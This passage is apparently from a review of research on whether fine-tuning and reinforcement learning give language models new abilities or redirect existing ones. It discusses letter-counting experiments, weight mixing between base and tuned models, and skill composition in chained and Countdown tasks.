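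Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the internal states, except when the learning rate was higher and pretraining had included little practice on b's. Similarly, in Laubrock's experiment with about 2,000 authorship labels, training changed a real language model's answers but hardly affected what probes could read.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again. If pretraining had included many questions about b's, the models regained the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. If such questions had been rare, they needed about 3,000. Both were faster than a control model that had learned to count only b's, which needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's.

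They repeated the test with a 91-million-parameter language model that wrote children's stories from instructions, including requests for a plot twist. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing twists, then retrained it on stories with twists. In the harshest version, which trained the model to ignore requests for a twist, only 12% of its stories still had one, as few as in a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% or 44% of its stories had a twist, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control.

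Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% is nine stories versus five, which could easily be chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never fell as far in the control.

### Conditions for a new ability

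Fine-tuning sometimes taught the small models to count b's properly. The table shows accuracy on strings without the shortcut after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, for a model whose pretraining included b in only one in 1,000 counting questions. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 27.1%.

| Learning rate | No training strings with the shortcut | Half | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
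| 10⁻⁵ | 99.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 51.8% | 23.7% | 8.9% | 0% |

The model learned something other than the shortcut only when the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut failed in at least some of the training data. When the shortcut always worked, it was enough to fit the data, and the model learned nothing else at any learning rate.

The compiled model gives cleaner evidence because it started with no ability to count b's. At a learning rate of 10⁻² and without the shortcut, it reached 98.8%, compared with 27.2% at 10⁻³. It now attended to b's as well as a's, and brief retraining could restore its ability to count a's. At 10⁻¹ it counted b's perfectly, but the researchers could no longer restore its ability to count a's. Loos and Eberle's German-speaking models similarly relied more on altered weights as training got stronger.

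A high learning rate isn't always necessary, however. Another compiled model sorted letters and returned the fifth largest. When fine-tuned to return a letter from a different position, it reached 91.1% accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, because it could keep the sorting and change only the position it read from. Rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² damaged the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5% and 52.6%, respectively.

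Even learning to count b's may partly reuse an old ability, since a model that counts a's might only need to apply the same mechanism to another letter. The experiments show what fine-tuning can do under known conditions, but not which of those conditions ordinary instruction tuning meets. Instruction-tuning data are so varied that one shortcut will rarely work on all of them, and learning rates for tiny models don't carry over to large ones.

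### Tuning at reduced strength

If tuning mostly redirects abilities, it may also make some of them harder to use. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tested this without any training, by mixing the weights of base and tuned models:

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base).

The parameter λ sets how the weights of a base model and its tuned version are combined. At λ = 0 the result is the base model, at λ = 1 the tuned one, and at λ = 0.5 every weight lies halfway between the two. The experiment covered nine values of λ in 18 pairs of models and measured performance on 21 language tasks, such as classification and extracting answers from a text. Each prompt contained solved examples from which the model could infer the task.

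The best score always came at less than full strength, usually at λ around 0.5 to 0.6. In 17 of the 18 pairs, a mixture beat both the base and the tuned model.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture (λ) | Change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (0.5) | −15.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (0.25) | −16.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 (0.5) | −10.0 |
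| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (0.625) | −0.9 |

The last column compares the best mixture with the fully tuned model on open-ended requests. The mixture did worse in every pair where the researchers could make this comparison. For some large models the trade-off was mild. For example, Llama-2 70B at λ = 0.625 improved by 5.9% on the language tasks relative to the tuned model and lost at most 1% of its win rate.

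The gains are slightly overstated because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine mixtures on the same tasks they report. The tuned model beat its base in half of the pairs, so tuning doesn't generally damage learning from examples. The researchers don't identify the cause of the difference between tuned models and mixtures, but chattiness can't explain all of it, since for some multiple-choice tasks they compared only the probabilities of the given answers.

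The results fit the routing account, because abilities that full-strength tuning had partly hidden became easier to use when the researchers reduced its strength. But the results are not much evidence against the new-capability account, because a mixture could also keep part of a new ability, and base models already do these tasks fairly well.

### Combining skills through further training

The best candidates for added ability come from tasks where a model knows each step but can't put the steps together. (Some additions are trivial. No base model could know what Zhou's meaningless codes stood for, so training had to supply it.)

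*Select and Improve* (2026) used chained problems, in which a model evaluates or inverts a function over a finite number system at each step and passes the result to the next. One model saw two-step chains in supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on chains of three to five steps then improved it substantially. Another model could solve the individual steps but had seen no chains in fine-tuning, and the same reinforcement learning did not improve it. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers the model produces, and this model may have produced almost none.

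So supervised examples seem to have started the skill and reinforcement learning extended it. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, where reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The starting point probably matters, but nobody seems to have established exactly what a model needs before reinforcement learning.

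*OMEGA* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and found much less transfer. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but the models almost always failed when a problem required two skills together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These results come from training on separate skills and provide little evidence about what today's strongest models can do after far more training.

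*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) offers more support for the idea that training adds abilities. It used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 50, one solution is (7 × 8) − (2 × 3), which splits the work into two equal parts. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training. They learned balanced solutions like the one above before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions such as 8 − (7 − (3 − 2)), where each operation is nested in the right-hand side of the previous one.

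A model can become much more accurate on long problems without gaining a new ability, just by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete a five-step chain correctly 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it will complete the chain 59% of the time, which can look like a new skill.

In the failed run in *Select and Improve*, the model also had the individual skills, and reinforcement learning could have made them more reliable, yet the model didn't learn to chain them. The two-part examples are therefore the best evidence in these studies that supervised training can supply something the model lacked. But this evidence comes from test scores on an artificial task. To show that training built new computation, researchers would need to find the components that pass a result from one step to the next and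 check that the model had nothing equivalent before fine-tuning.
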